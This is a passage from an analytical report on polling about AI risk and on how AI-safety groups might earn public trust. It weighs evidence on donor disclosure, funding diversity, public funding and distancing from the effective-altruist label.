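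An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos gives more detail by party. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society.

| View of AI | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for society | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
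| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |

The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction cannot be compared directly with Shor's 64%, because Shor asked whether AI could pose a threat, which is easier to agree with. The difference in wording could explain the entire gap, so the lower figure does not show that the administration's campaign succeeded.

In his one comparison over time, Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in a single week as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. That week's news included Coxon's resignation, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown and the attack on effective altruism. The figures don't show how much effect each had, and any of them could have drawn attention to the others.

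The gap between the parties is also hard to interpret. Republicans may have worried less because Trump called the danger a hoax, or they may already have been less worried. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after mid-September to tell, and no such pair of polls seems to have been published, either on the danger or on effective altruism itself. The best evidence so far about opinions of effective altruism is Robinson's impression that people have become more curious about it, and he has an obvious reason to be hopeful.

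### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Disclosure has the most research behind it, but mainly as a way to help people judge a source. British participants trusted the tobacco-funded foundation less once they knew who paid for it, which is what disclosure should achieve. There is much less evidence that disclosure makes people trust a field more. Only 2% of the economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues thought their peers disclosed conflicts properly, even though almost all major economics journals require disclosure.

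Advocates of disclosure often rely on what people say they want. Responsible Statecraft (2022), for example, took a poll as proof that think tanks could raise their credibility by naming their donors. Transparify also campaigns for openness but says that transparency does not guarantee trust. A group would probably gain more trust by disclosing favourable terms as well as donors' names. In the economics experiment, trust rose by 12% when the owner of private data gave up the right to review the paper. An evaluator could publish the equivalent terms of its agreement with an AI company.

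Some indirect evidence suggests that more varied funding increases trust. In the trans-fat experiment, a study by Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness. Adding any one other partner raised the score to about 4.2, which was not a statistically significant rise. Adding all three raised it significantly, to 4.56, but every partnership without Kellogg's scored at least 4.86. In the experiment on modified grain, adding all three partners produced a similar rise, but it was not statistically significant. If people judge donors the same way, an AI-safety group with several independent funders will gain some trust, but not enough to make up for one funder whom the public distrusts.

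The evidence on whether public funding increases trust is mixed. The American doctors trusted NIH trials most. But *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* cites a 2013 survey in which 66% of people in the United Kingdom had a great deal of trust in university scientists, 34% in government scientists and 32% in industry scientists. The public may therefore trust government-funded research more when universities do it than when government laboratories do.

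Public funders can also bias research. Barrios and colleagues cite a study in which government-funded economists reported larger benefits from government spending. A US administration that has called AI risk a hoax would have a stake in the results of the research it funded, just as a philanthropist who fears AI does. Public money is most useful alongside private donations, because the two kinds of funders are likely to have different biases.

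The evidence is weakest for keeping a distance from the effective-altruist label. Nobody seems to have tested whether the label changes how people judge a warning about AI. Anthropic's leaders had disowned the label long before the White House memo, and the memo named them anyway. In the tobacco survey, people trusted a foundation with a neutral name until they learned where its money came from. A safety group that dropped the label but kept the same donors could lose trust in the same way.
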